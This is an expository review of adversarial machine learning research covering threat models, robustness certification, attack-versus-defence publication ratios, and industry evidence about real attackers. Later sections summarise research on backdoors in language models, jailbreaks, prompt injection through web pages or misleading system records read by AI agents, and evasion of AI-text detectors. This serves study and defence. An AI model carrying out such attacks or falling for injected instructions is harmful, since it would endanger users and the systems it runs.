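The difference between 20 and 8 matters if failed attempts have serious consequences. Goodfellow compared two cases. Someone who walks up to a guarded entrance in patterned glasses, hoping to fool face recognition, risks arrest with every failure. Someone who uploads fake images from anonymous accounts to see which ones a detector misses risks almost nothing. At the entrance, robust accuracy is useful because it indicates how many people could get in with the right glasses. It becomes less useful if the intruders can buy the same system and test it at home, although they still need someone in their group whose face can fool it.

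In his 2018 dissent, Goodfellow also began with a particular attacker and disagreed mainly about what to measure. He suggested choosing a model according to how often attackers are likely to appear. By that standard, one defence of the time was better than none only if attackers of the specified kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

### Small changes as a minimal test

Supporters of norm-bounded research reply that a secure model should at least withstand tiny changes. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues conceded in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that the norm-bounded setting does not match real threats well. But they thought a model that fails against norm-bounded attacks will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, since an attacker who can make any change can also make a small one.

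This argument is persuasive when attackers control every pixel, as they do when they upload a file, but less so when they have to work through a camera. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, and concluded that most relevant attackers could not make small changes to a model's input. The specially made objects they put in front of vision systems fooled the model in some video frames but not in others. An attacker with a printed sticker can make much larger changes than the norm-bounded formula allows, but has far less control over individual pixels. A model that fails the norm-bounded test might therefore still resist the sticker.

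A model that passes the test may not be secure either, as the background attack on the MNIST network showed. Training for the test can even do harm. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that changed the correct label, according to human judges. Models trained to ignore small changes kept the old label, which was now wrong. Some of these models were mathematically proven to give the same output for any change within the limit, so they were certain to mislabel images whose correct label had changed within it.

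*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) raises a related problem with such proofs. A certificate proves that the label stays the same for every input within a certain distance of the original, but not that the label is right. An adversarial example can therefore have a certificate, and a classifier that gives every picture the same label would have one for every picture. Cullen and colleagues worry that users who hear the word "guaranteed" will neglect other precautions.

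The minimal test is therefore most useful for exposing weak models. It is a poor target for training unless researchers also check how the model behaves outside the limit.

### Capable attackers and future ones

Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how the system works. In cryptography this is called Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883, and it seems to justify white-box tests. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the results of such tests as cautious estimates of how a model will fare against attackers with less access.

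But Kerckhoffs' principle concerns only what attackers know. The norm-bounded setting gives them complete knowledge of the model while forbidding almost every action.

Security engineers also accept that they can rarely make a system unbreakable, so they try to make attacks not worth the effort. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers usually failed on their first attempt, even when they knew all the software and the model's parameters. The researchers suggested that systems should stop answering after several bad inputs. Robust accuracy on a fixed set of images does not measure this kind of protection.

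Another argument for norm-bounded research is that a threat absent today may appear later, when it is too late to start work on a defence. Gilmer and colleagues agreed that researchers should anticipate threats, but preferred ones with some basis in real systems. Language models have since provided a partial test of the argument. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, explain why the old limit on the size of a change doesn't fit jailbreaks. The limit makes sense for a photograph of a cat because a large enough change could turn it into a picture of a dog, and "dog" would then be correct. Instructions for making a bomb are harmful whatever the prompt was, so researchers let the attacker write anything. They therefore could not simply transfer defences built around small changes to chatbots.

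The testing methods were more useful than the defences. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) say in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that the lesson against relying on obscurity still holds for language models, although good evaluations now take much more human effort.

An author worried about a future attacker can describe that attacker as precisely as a present one. The possibility of future attackers is a reason to accept hypothetical attackers, as ACM CCS does if they are plausible, but it does not justify leaving the attacker out.

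### When ordinary security is enough

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) took the criticism further in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They argued that most companies can manage the risk more cheaply without robust models, even if someone might attack them.

They began with a simple model of costs. A normal model is right on a share A of ordinary inputs, a robust model gives up z of that accuracy, and a share p of all inputs are attacks. Every attack on the normal model succeeds, while the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when:

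**z = A × p**

If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, so it can lose at most 0.95 percentage points. The invented classifier above lost 8 points. Even if it handled attacks as well as ordinary inputs, it would be worth using only if more than 8.4% of inputs were attacks. This ignores the cost of training, which can easily be 100 to 1,000 times higher for a robust model.

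The answer changes if attacks are more expensive than ordinary errors. A lender that approves a bad loan by mistake can often recover some of the money, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, then under the same model the threshold for the invented classifier is about 0.09%, or one input in 1,100.

Raff and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk without robust training. A company can require a payment card before anyone uses its model, or retrain the model regularly so that attacks go out of date. It can also have people check a random sample of predictions, which helps estimate p. To prevent poisoning, it can attach a digital signature to each training example and its label, so that later tampering can be detected.

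Raff and colleagues then applied these ideas to eight incidents and demonstrations. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese tax office, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. The researchers thought registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys would have been a better solution than a more robust face recognition model.

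Their argument fails when attackers can reverse-engineer the product. Cylance sold antivirus software that used machine learning and a list for recognising legitimate programs. Researchers extracted text from the list and added it to malware, which the detector then classified as harmless. Any home user could have done the same in private, so a sign-up rule or a limit on queries would not have helped. Raff and colleagues concluded that robust machine learning was one of the few workable remedies.

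They make further exceptions for governments, banks, and companies whose models are built into other companies' products. They also expect that, as a company closes off easier routes, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest one left.

The weakest part of the case is its estimates of how often attacks happen, which are based on judgement rather than records of attacks. Some of the remedies also assume that the attacker uses the service. In prompt injection, the attacker may do no more than write a web page that an honest customer's AI agent later reads, and checking the customer's payment card does not prevent this.

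### Robustness as basic science

Raff and colleagues still argue for research on attacks and defences that most companies would not need. If trivial changes can produce absurd errors, scientists should want to know what the model has learned and why. Schwinn and colleagues go further and describe the main aim of robustness research as fundamental insight rather than the immediate protection of real systems.

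Carlini and colleagues gave two reasons to study robustness even when there is no attacker. One is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, while a deliberate search may find it quickly. The other is to measure how far machines still differ from people. A classifier can match human accuracy on ordinary photographs but do no better than guessing after changes to the images that hardly affect a person's accuracy.

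Recent work on superposition is a good example of this kind of science. A network in superposition represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts must overlap. Suppose a network has two dimensions and three concepts, whose directions are 120° apart. If an attacker pushes the internal state one unit toward the first concept, the network's readings for the other two each fall by half a unit. In a large network with thousands of overlapping concepts, many small pushes could add up to a wrong answer.

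Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in small artificial networks. Changing the amount of superposition in these networks changed their robustness. Adversarial training changed the amount of superposition, both in these networks and in ResNet18, a real image classifier. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that in artificial networks, the input changes found by projected gradient descent matched those the theory predicted from overlaps between features. These experiments make superposition a credible cause of adversarial examples, but they don't show that it is the main cause in large networks.

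Naming an attacker would add nothing to these experiments. Gilmer and colleagues accepted this use of small changes, and suggested that researchers present more of this work as machine learning and less as security. Theorists still use the setting with similar caution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the set of permitted changes "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

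### What a compulsory threat model gains and excludes

Researchers who have no attacker in mind still have to specify which changes to the input they allow. Otherwise, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false, because anyone can defeat a classifier by replacing the whole picture. A norm bound is enough for this purpose, though not for a security conference.

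Work on natural robustness needs a different description. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how an environment will change, asks researchers to report details such as the test conditions, sensor errors and severity of the consequences "without inventing an attacker". A study of robustness to fog could report all this and still fall outside the scope of USENIX Security.

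The requirement helps papers that do claim a security benefit. Authors who have to describe the vandal are more likely to realise that he could put a bag over the stop sign. They can also choose a suitable measure, such as the number of tries before an account is blocked, and consider defences outside the model. The requirement also makes results easier to compare. *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) found that loose descriptions of what attackers know had made attacks on image classifiers hard to compare.

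Requiring a threat model also gives authors a reason to invent an attacker for work that doesn't need one. Many papers described a vandal who alters stop signs to fool self-driving cars long before any conference made threat models compulsory. Reviewers can reject a paper because its attacker is implausible, but they may then lose a sound result about learning that was presented as security only because its authors felt obliged to do so.

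Rando and colleagues propose that authors state whether they are studying a real vulnerability or trying to advance scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge the paper accordingly. Under that rule, a security conference could reasonably require papers to name an attacker, but ICML should not. The superposition experiments could be published at ICML with little loss. Authors would find it harder to choose a venue for a paper that uses adversarial search to find rare failures in a self-driving car. Its methods come from security research and its results could prevent accidents, but it involves no attacker besides the person running the test.

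## Which robustness questions gained ground, and which lost it?

If security reviewers and machine learning reviewers want different things from a paper, the two kinds of conference should publish different research. The broadest comparison so far is Zhang's May 2026 study of attacks and defences, which draws on the papers cited in 16 SoK papers. Zhang classed a paper as an attack if it mainly demonstrated or improved a way to exploit a weakness, and as a defence if it mainly prevented, detected or limited such attacks. He excluded surveys, benchmarks and papers in which neither side dominated. This left 1,162 distinct papers, of which 644 were attacks and 518 were defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

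### Attacks and defences by venue

The imbalance was much larger at security venues than at AI venues. Zhang's AI category includes the three general machine learning conferences, the general AI conference AAAI, and the computer vision conferences CVPR, ICCV and ECCV.

| Venue | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|
| **All security venues (189 attacks, 90 defences)** | **2.10** |
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
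| IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| NDSS | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | 1.95 |
| **All AI venues (332 attacks, 297 defences)** | **1.12** |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| AAAI | 0.71 |
| CVPR | 4.64 |
| ICCV | 10.00 |
| ECCV | 17.00 |

Attacks made up 68% of the papers from security venues, close to the 72% that Apruzzese and colleagues found among 88 earlier papers. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each had slightly more papers on defences than on attacks.

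All three vision conferences favoured attacks more heavily than any of the four main security conferences, even though they have no tradition of security reviewing. A literature can therefore come to favour attacks without security reviewers. Zhang suggests that vision researchers came to use attacks as a standard way of exposing a model's weaknesses, while defences rarely gained lasting trust. The most extreme figures may rest on very few papers. ECCV's ratio could come from 17 attacks and one defence, in which case a second defence would have halved it.

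### Why attacks may be easier to publish

Zhang argues that the field rewards people for finding weaknesses more than for fixing them. Part of the reason is that an attack paper only has to show that one model fails under one set of conditions, while a defence paper claims that a whole class of attacks will fail. Reviewers of a defence can always ask about another attack, another dataset or the loss of accuracy. Someone may also break the defence later, as happened to most early defences for image classifiers, whereas a successful attack still counts as a discovery after the flaw has gone.

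Attackers can easily do original work because each new model or interface is a target nobody has attacked before. Attacks can also take far fewer resources than defenses. Researchers with fairly ordinary laboratory equipment can steal a neural network by physically measuring the device that runs it, while preventing this may require the manufacturer to redesign the hardware. Companies that build defenses often keep them secret, so the published record probably understates how much defensive work exists.

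Defences can also interfere with each other. *Landseer* reports experiments that combined several defences on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. To check earlier findings, the researchers paired adversarial training with five other kinds of defence, including watermarks that prove who owns a model and methods that protect the privacy of training data. In all five pairings, accuracy or one of the protections became noticeably worse. The outcome depends on the combination, though, and removing unusual examples from the data before adversarial training improved both protections. A reviewer who knows this can reasonably ask anyone proposing a defence for extra experiments, but has no similar reason to ask for them from someone proposing an attack.

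Zhang considers two objections. The first is that researchers need to learn how systems fail before they can protect them, so a young field should produce more attacks. Zhang accepts this for new areas but points out that the gap opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021, when a maturing field should have been closing it. The second is that plenty of defences exist but companies can't use them because they slow systems down or require new hardware, so the field needs engineers more than papers. Zhang replies that protections known only inside companies don't help anyone else learn what works. This is fair, but the objection still weakens the ratio as a measure of security, because it counts an unused defence the same as a widely used one.

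### How far the ratios can be trusted

Zhang notes that 11 of the 16 SoK papers cite more attacks than defences, and concludes that a few outliers do not explain the imbalance. They do not explain its direction, but two papers heavily affect its size. One, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attacks and 5 defences. The other, on certified robustness (mathematical proofs of robustness), cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. The next table leaves out each in turn. It sums the counts from the individual SoK papers, so a work cited in two of them counts twice and the overall ratio is higher than 1.24.

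| SoK papers included | Attacks | Defences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| All except the one on black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| All except the one on certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |

A different choice of SoK papers could therefore have produced near balance or almost two attacks for every defence.

The same problem affects the comparison between venues. Research on certified robustness is mathematical and has probably appeared mostly at machine learning conferences. Suppose, as an invented example, that 120 of the 162 defences in that SoK paper came from AI venues and that no other SoK paper cited them. Without them, AI venues would have 332 attacks and 177 defences, or 1.88 attacks per defence, close to the 2.10 at security venues. Much of the difference could therefore come from one topic. The SoK paper on black-box attacks may also have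 supplied many of the attacks from vision conferences, since image classifiers are the usual target.

The citations also depend on who chose them. The researchers who wrote the SoK papers may know security conferences best for attacks and machine learning conferences best for defences. Zhang checked 21 other surveys, 15 of which allowed a comparison. The average ratio in those 15 was 2.15, but individual ratios ranged from 0.3 to 5.1, again depending largely on the survey's subject.

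Even a perfect count of published papers would not show what reviewers prefer. If a security conference received 200 attack papers and 100 defence papers and accepted 15% of each, it would publish twice as many attacks as defences (30 and 15), even though its reviewers treated both kinds alike. Authors may send attacks to security conferences because attacks suit the subject, or because they expect reviewers there to like them. Separating these explanations would require the rejected papers too.

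Because SoK papers lag behind new research, most of what Zhang counted probably also predates the rush into language models.

### One recent programme, topic by topic

Accepted conference papers are the best recent evidence on the individual questions. The NDSS Symposium lists 265 papers for 2026. The next table sorts the relevant ones by question, based on their titles, and counts each paper once. It leaves out related subjects such as watermarks, deepfakes and model theft.

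| Question | Papers at NDSS 2026 |
|---|---|
| Getting past a language model's safety training or instructions | 10 |
| Security of systems built around language models | 7 |
| Backdoors | 6 |
| Recovering or identifying training data | 5 |
| Evading fraud detectors, traffic monitors and other security tools | 4 |
| Misleading cameras and other sensors in the physical world | 3 |
| General defences against adversarial examples | 3 |
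| Natural robustness and distribution shift | 1 |
| Certified robustness | 0 |

About half of these 39 papers concern language models or agents built on them. Titles are a rough guide to a paper's topic, and one conference in one year cannot show a trend, so the table is more useful when read alongside other conference programmes and the history of each question.

### Altered images

Defences against small changes to images have lost prominence at security conferences but have not disappeared. NDSS accepted MIMIR, by Xu and colleagues, which trains a model to fill in hidden parts of images, with the aim of making it robust to adversarial examples. It also accepted a method by Shen and colleagues for detecting adversarial examples sent to commercial services. Ghosh and colleagues presented their form of adversarial training, which needs less computation, at SaTML in the same year. The volunteer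 list of security papers had more attacks on image classifiers in 2024 than in any of the four previous years, so the number of papers may not have fallen. Their share of conference papers has probably fallen, because the programmes grew and researchers working on images turned to generative models.

Machine learning conferences have been the main venue for this work. *Landseer* covers notable defences published over about 12 years and records where their 54 sources appeared. NeurIPS had 11, ICML nine and ICLR eight, compared with three at ACM CCS, two at USENIX Security and one each at IEEE S&P and NDSS. The rest came from other conferences, journals and informal publications. The tally covers seven kinds of defence, including fairness and privacy, so robustness to altered images is only part of it. It also describes older research. The six evasion defences that *Landseer* examines closely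 date from 2015 to 2019, and none of the defences it examines is later than 2023.

Researchers moved on before they had solved the problem. Rando and colleagues call it a "toy" problem and say it is still largely unsolved after a decade.

### Certified robustness

Certified robustness is almost absent from recent security conference programmes, apart from SaTML's. No NDSS 2026 paper has it in its title. IEEE S&P published the large SoK paper on the subject in 2023 and still listed verification of learning algorithms as a topic for 2026, so the field has not excluded the work. NDSS's rule against proofs without an implementation may discourage some authors.

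A technical limitation of the methods probably matters more. Zhang reports that certificates that work for small models often do not extend to larger ones, so researchers have to start again as models grow. Language models pose a deeper difficulty, because a proof needs a precise statement of what must never happen and which inputs the attacker may use. For an image classifier, the proof must rule out a wrong label on any image within a distance ε of the original. Nobody has a comparable formula for a harmful answer to an arbitrary prompt.

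The idea survives where someone can write such a formula. At USENIX Security in 2025, Qu and colleagues presented a watermark that hides a pattern in AI-generated text to identify the user who requested it. According to papers.cool's *USENIX-Sec.2025*, they proved that the watermark withstands an average of up to 17 edits per paragraph. The number of edits plays the same role as ε does for images. The watermark also has an obvious attacker, someone who rewrites a text to avoid being traced, but that person could make more edits than the proof covers.

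### Natural robustness and distribution shift

Distribution shift means that the data a model is used on differ from its training data, as when a vision model trained on images taken in sunshine is used in fog. General research on this has stayed outside the main security conferences, and USENIX and ACM CCS now explicitly exclude much of it in their scope rules.

Security researchers still study robustness to gradual changes in data when the model has a security purpose. The only such paper in the NDSS table, by Deng and colleagues, concerns website fingerprinting, in which an attacker guesses which sites someone visits from patterns in their encrypted traffic. As the web changes, so does the traffic, and the attacker's model gets worse unless it is robust to the change. A similar study of street-sign photographs would have no obvious place at NDSS.

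This is the clearest case of a venue's definition of security determining which questions appear there. It is less clear that the rules reduced the total amount of research, since researchers can still publish the work at NeurIPS. Security conferences were never the main venue for this work and had published little of it.

### Malware, traffic and physical objects

Security conferences have long specialised in attacks that have to produce a working result. At NDSS 2026, Liu and colleagues showed how an attacker might get malicious network traffic past a machine learning detector while learning only whether the detector had flagged each attempt. In their abstract, they call the robustness of such detectors "largely unexplored". This is surprising, since researchers began attacking traffic detectors more than a decade earlier, but it suggests that these detectors received less attention than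 image classifiers did.

Researchers have also begun studying detectors of AI-generated text, which have some of the same problems as spam filters. Meng and colleagues used gradients to edit AI-written text so that detectors would miss it, and succeeded against two commercial products. Shen and colleagues tested hate speech detectors on 7,838 samples generated with six language models, and their strongest attack worked 96.6% of the time. Both papers appeared at USENIX Security in 2025. Both attackers want to preserve the text's meaning, so limiting how much they can change makes more sense than it does for many altered photographs.

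Three papers at NDSS 2026 dealt with cameras and similar sensors, covering attacks using near-infrared light, weaknesses in thermal cameras, and systems that follow a moving target. Vision researchers also study physical attacks, so these questions are not exclusive to security conferences. Zhang's collection includes two surveys of physical attacks, which cite 94 and 86 attack papers.

The volunteer list includes five papers about evading malware detectors and similar software from 2023 and none from 2024, which is too erratic to establish a trend. If security reviewers had strongly redirected robustness research towards realistic attacks, the number of these papers should have grown first.

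### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning is prominent at security conferences, particularly in the form of backdoors. The first machine learning session in USENIX's 2026 programme had eight papers, all on poisoned data, backdoors or tampered models. At least four were about language models. Four papers presented attacks, three offered defences, and one questioned existing ways of detecting backdoors. This was one of several machine learning sessions, and organisers group similar papers, so it does not represent the whole conference.

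One of the defences, Lethe, dilutes a backdoor by merging the suspect model with a clean one trained on a small dataset. Chen and colleagues tested it on five language models against eight backdoor attacks, and it reduced the success of advanced attacks by up to 98%. They also tested it against attacks designed to get around it, as image researchers had learned to do.

The threat is easier to believe now because of how people obtain models. In 2016, a company training its own image classifier had to worry about whoever supplied the photographs, but downloading a finished model today also means trusting everyone who trained, altered or uploaded it. In the same session, Liu and colleagues examined model files that can run malicious code when opened. They found 22 ways that five popular frameworks load such files, and existing scanners missed 19 of them. With a result like this, an author can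 easily name an attacker, a target and a route between them.

Machine learning researchers still study poisoning, which Rando and colleagues include among the questions that have become harder since language models arrived. In older experiments, a trigger such as a small patch on an image made the classifier give one particular wrong label, so success was easy to count. An attacker may now want a model to spread misinformation whenever a certain topic comes up, and someone has to judge whether each answer contains misinformation.

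### Privacy

Security conferences were publishing privacy attacks long before the recent growth, and still do. The usual attack is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Four paper titles at NDSS 2026 mention it, and USENIX accepted at least two more papers on it in the first round for its 2026 symposium. Du and colleagues cut the computation needed for a strong attack to less than 5% of what earlier methods used.

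The other paper, by Tong and colleagues, responds to the difficulty of testing membership inference on language models. A proper test needs some texts that were in the training data and comparable ones that were not. Rando and colleagues point out that the boundary between the two groups is unclear, because developers rarely disclose their training data and copies of the same text may appear in many places. Tong and colleagues instead studied the tokenizer, the component that breaks text into the units a model reads. They could train tokenizers from scratch and so know exactly what had gone into them, and they found that tokenizers also reveal information about their training data.

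Security reviewers also accept papers that question the strength of attacks in this area. In the same round, USENIX accepted a paper by Deng and colleagues that found attacks for recovering the prompt behind an AI-generated image less effective than earlier papers had reported. SaTML published a similar criticism in 2025 by Meeus and colleagues, who described a surge of membership inference papers on language models, many with flawed tests. Privacy has therefore remained a topic at security conferences while its researchers changed targets, and it was already the subject Carlini most often took to them.

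### Whole systems

Research on attacks against complete AI systems has grown the most clearly, because many of these systems did not exist in 2018. The seven papers in the NDSS table include two that propose security architectures for applications and agents, and several that study the software that runs language models for large numbers of users.

Pasquini and colleagues developed a defence at this level for AI agents that run computer systems. After showing that misleading records could cause an agent to damage the system, they built a filter that cleans the records before the agent reads them. System records have a predictable structure and contain little text written by users, so the filter can remove suspicious material without losing much. In their experiments, it reliably blocked the attacks and did not affect the agent's normal performance.

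The filter doesn't make the language model more robust, so a reviewer interested in learning algorithms might find little in it, though one interested in protecting the system would regard it as a solution. This kind of research fits security conferences unusually well, and their rules about threat surfaces encourage it. But once the agents arrived, researchers would probably have written these papers under the old rules too.

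### Language models as the main rival explanation

Language models quickly became a topic at security conferences. Of the ten NDSS papers about getting past a model's training or instructions, eight mention jailbreaks or prompt injection in their titles. Neither was a recognised topic at these conferences when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

These papers may not have displaced others. NDSS accepted 54 more papers for 2026 than for 2025, so it could have added all 17 in the first two rows of the table without accepting fewer on other topics. Researchers' time is harder to expand. Someone who spends a year on jailbreaks has less time for image classifiers, so the older question loses ground even if reviewers reject no papers about it.

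The timing favours this explanation over the new rules. USENIX published its requirement for a four-part threat model in late July 2025, about two weeks before its 2025 symposium, where the session on images was already mostly about generative models. AI had been the leading topic at NDSS earlier that year. Reviewers may have had informal expectations much earlier, so reviewing could still have had some influence. However, researchers were evidently changing subject at several kinds of conference at once. SaTML also turned towards language models, although it accepts work without a realistic attacker, and ICML published the criticism by Rando and colleagues in 2026.

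Rando and colleagues think this change has made progress harder, partly because attacks and their success are harder to define. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and a non-expert may be unable to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. Researchers also disagree about what should count as an attack. For example, a user who gets a model to repeat a harmful sentence they supplied has learned nothing new.

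The strongest attack is also harder to find with text than with images. With images, automated gradient search usually beats a person, so researchers could test every defence in a fairly standard way. Text is made of separate words and characters, which makes gradients much less useful, and skilled people still find better jailbreaks than automated methods do. A defence that survives an automated test may therefore fail against an experienced person. Some researchers now want models to stay safe even if an attacker retrains them. That attacker is stronger than any in the image experiments, where being allowed to retrain the classifier would have made the attack trivial.

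Researchers often use another language model as a judge of whether answers are harmful, which can make a defence look better than it is. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers and the judge detects 80 of them. If a defender adds a filter that works much like the judge and blocks those 80, the judge will find nothing harmful in the rest, and the defence will get a perfect score even though 20 harmful answers still get through. A model that refuses every request would also get a perfect score, despite being useless. Companies also update their commercial models without announcing it, so another team may be unable to repeat the test a month later.

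These difficulties could change the balance of attacks and defences even if reviewers favour neither. A chatbot's defender has to consider every possible prompt, while an attacker still needs only one that works. If this difference affects the balance, research on language models should contain relatively more attacks.

Zhang's collection of surveys offers a weak test. Four surveys about language models cite a total of 156 attacks and 86 defences, or 1.8 attacks per defence. The three surveys of adversarial examples for which both figures are available cite 108 attacks and 83 defences, or 1.3 attacks per defence. The difference is in the expected direction, but the four ratios for language models range from 0.8 to 5.1, so replacing one survey could reverse the difference. The SoK paper on guardrails against jailbreaks cites more defences than attacks because defences are its subject.

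## Are the attackers in published papers closer to real ones?

USENIX Security and ACM CCS wrote their rules on threat models for 2026, but security reviewers could have insisted on realistic attackers long before. To see what those reviewers had accepted, Apruzzese and five colleagues read all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that the four main security conferences published from 2019 to 2021, and compared them with three cases from industry. Four of the six worked for companies, including Meta and Norton.

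### What reviewers accepted from 2019 to 2021

| Feature | Share of the 88 papers |
|---|---|
| Concerned attacks, not defences | 72% |
| Considered evasion | 52% |
| Tested only deep learning | 89% |
| Ran experiments on images | 63% |
| Considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection | 5% |
| Used standard benchmarks | 80% |
| Experimented on a real system | 20% |
| Never mentioned costs | 27% |
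| Released their code | 51% |

These experiments look much like those at machine learning conferences. The field began with spam and intrusion detection, yet only about four papers in three years dealt with malware, phishing or intrusions. Peer review at security conferences alone had not made the research realistic.

The move to security conferences may still have made some difference. Apruzzese and colleagues did not read the robustness papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where real systems may have been even rarer. The percentages also describe experiments more than attackers. For example, someone who uploads banned pictures is a realistic attacker and has to fool an image classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that no single paper is wrong to test a neural network on images, and object only to the blind spots created when most papers do so.

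A smaller review supports the same conclusion. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) reports that Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers from leading security conferences between 2011 and 2021 and found that 60% relied on an inappropriate threat model.

Some of the 88 papers did have convincing attackers. Nasr and colleagues disguised live network traffic without knowing which packets would come next, as a real attacker would have to. Xiao and colleagues exploited the software that shrinks a picture before it reaches a model, so that the shrunken picture showed something different from the original. The model labelled the shrunken picture correctly, so the attack worked without causing the model to make an error.

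Apruzzese and colleagues also found that researchers labeled attackers inconsistently. Two papers assumed an attacker who knows everything about the model except its training data, but one called this white-box and the other gray-box. Two results labeled white-box may therefore involve attackers with different knowledge.

### What real attackers were doing

Facebook has to stop much the same spammer as the invented moderation filter described earlier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of defence:

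1. **Automation.** Facebook looks for bots and scripts, which stops attacks that send many queries in a short time.
2. **Access.** It checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
3. **Activity.** It compares the account's behaviour with that of normal users, for instance how fast it acts.
4. **Application.** It examines the content itself, partly with the kind of deep learning model that researchers usually attack.

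Facebook treats the fourth layer as its last line of defence. Spammers usually cannot tell which layer blocked them, and may get different responses to the same picture. Many published black-box attacks assume a single model that answers every query consistently, so they would probably fail before reaching the classifier. However, Apruzzese and colleagues do not report how many spammers each layer stops.

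They then looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory. In August 2022, searches of a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They also approached a security company whose phishing detector uses several image classifiers, such as ones that recognise logos and login forms. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of web pages and referred 9,174 to human analysts because it could not classify them confidently. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

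Phishers used simple tricks on those 100 pages. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. Some pages combined several tricks. None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and phishers had been using similar methods against text-recognition software for decades.

The sample has a serious weakness, because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A page that it misclassified with high confidence would have passed without any analyst seeing it, so the sample was unlikely to include the best gradient-based attacks. Biggio and Roli want testers to assume attacks that cause such high-confidence errors.

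*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* acknowledges that a blurred logo looks the same whether the phisher computed a gradient or guessed, and that the only way to be certain is to ask the phisher. Despite its title, the paper ends by allowing that some attackers might compute gradients, and it calls for forensic methods that could settle the question.

Their third case was a 2021 competition. Contestants had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that the pages looked the same on screen but got past seven detectors. After each attempt, they saw the probability of phishing that each detector assigned to the page. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the organisers ranked them by how many queries they had used.

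The winners needed 320 queries, the third-placed contestant 608 and the fourth-placed team 9,982. Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by counting queries, but here the ranking by queries did not reflect the work involved. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, finished on the last day. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. If every day is counted as a working day, the winners spent 84 person-days and the third-placed contestant 12. The real difference was probably smaller, because the winners had waited to see how their rivals did.

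The scoring also changed how the winners attacked. They had planned to copy the detectors, a common academic method that takes many queries, but dropped the plan when they saw that the leader had used only a few hundred. They relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. The fourth-placed team probably automated most of its work, an approach that a criminal with no limit on queries might well prefer.

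### Four proposals

Apruzzese and colleagues drew four positions from the survey and the cases:

- A threat model must cover every component of the system, including what the attacker knows about each and can do to it.
- It must also include the costs to the attacker and the defender. Human time and expertise count as costs.
- Companies and academics must work together. For example, companies could publish outlines of their systems or pay outsiders who find flaws.
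- Researchers must be able to release their code without being blamed for honest mistakes.

The rule at USENIX Security that authors describe threat surfaces beyond the learning algorithm resembles the first position, though USENIX does not credit it.

The second is harder to put into practice because outsiders rarely know an attacker's costs. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating them from the time it takes to write the attack's code, and admit that this is imperfect. They quote the head of AI at Sophos, another security company, who said that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable signature, rather than creating an adversarial example. Papers that report only computing time or queries leave out the work of building such a tool.

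Apruzzese and colleagues consider attackers with perfect knowledge appropriate in research, but think it reasonable for a company with a limited budget to deal with common threats first.

### How much access outsiders have

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed many more organisations in less depth. They recruited 271 participants from industry between April and July 2023, mainly through social media and professional chat groups, and asked them what outsiders could see or change in their systems.

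| Attack | Assumption in research | Answers from practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | The attacker knows the model and can submit inputs | Possible for 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | 8 of 11 attacks need 100 to 1,000 queries | 36.5% allow no queries, 15.5% fewer than 100, 4.8% between 100 and 1,000 |
| Poisoning | 13 of 16 papers alter 10–30% of the training data, and the rest alter more | 71.6% give outsiders no access to training data |
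| Backdoors | 20 of 32 papers alter 10–30% of the training data | 4.7% let outsiders reach both the training data and the finished model's inputs |

The percentages are shares of all 271 participants, and about a fifth skipped some of these questions.

White-box evasion, the usual setting for work on norm-bounded robustness, was therefore rare. Black-box evasion was possible for 34.6% of participants, ignoring the number of queries. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on a range of query counts that few systems allow. This mismatch matters less than it seems to, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 5,000. Another 24% of participants allowed at least 1,000 queries, and most of those set no limit.

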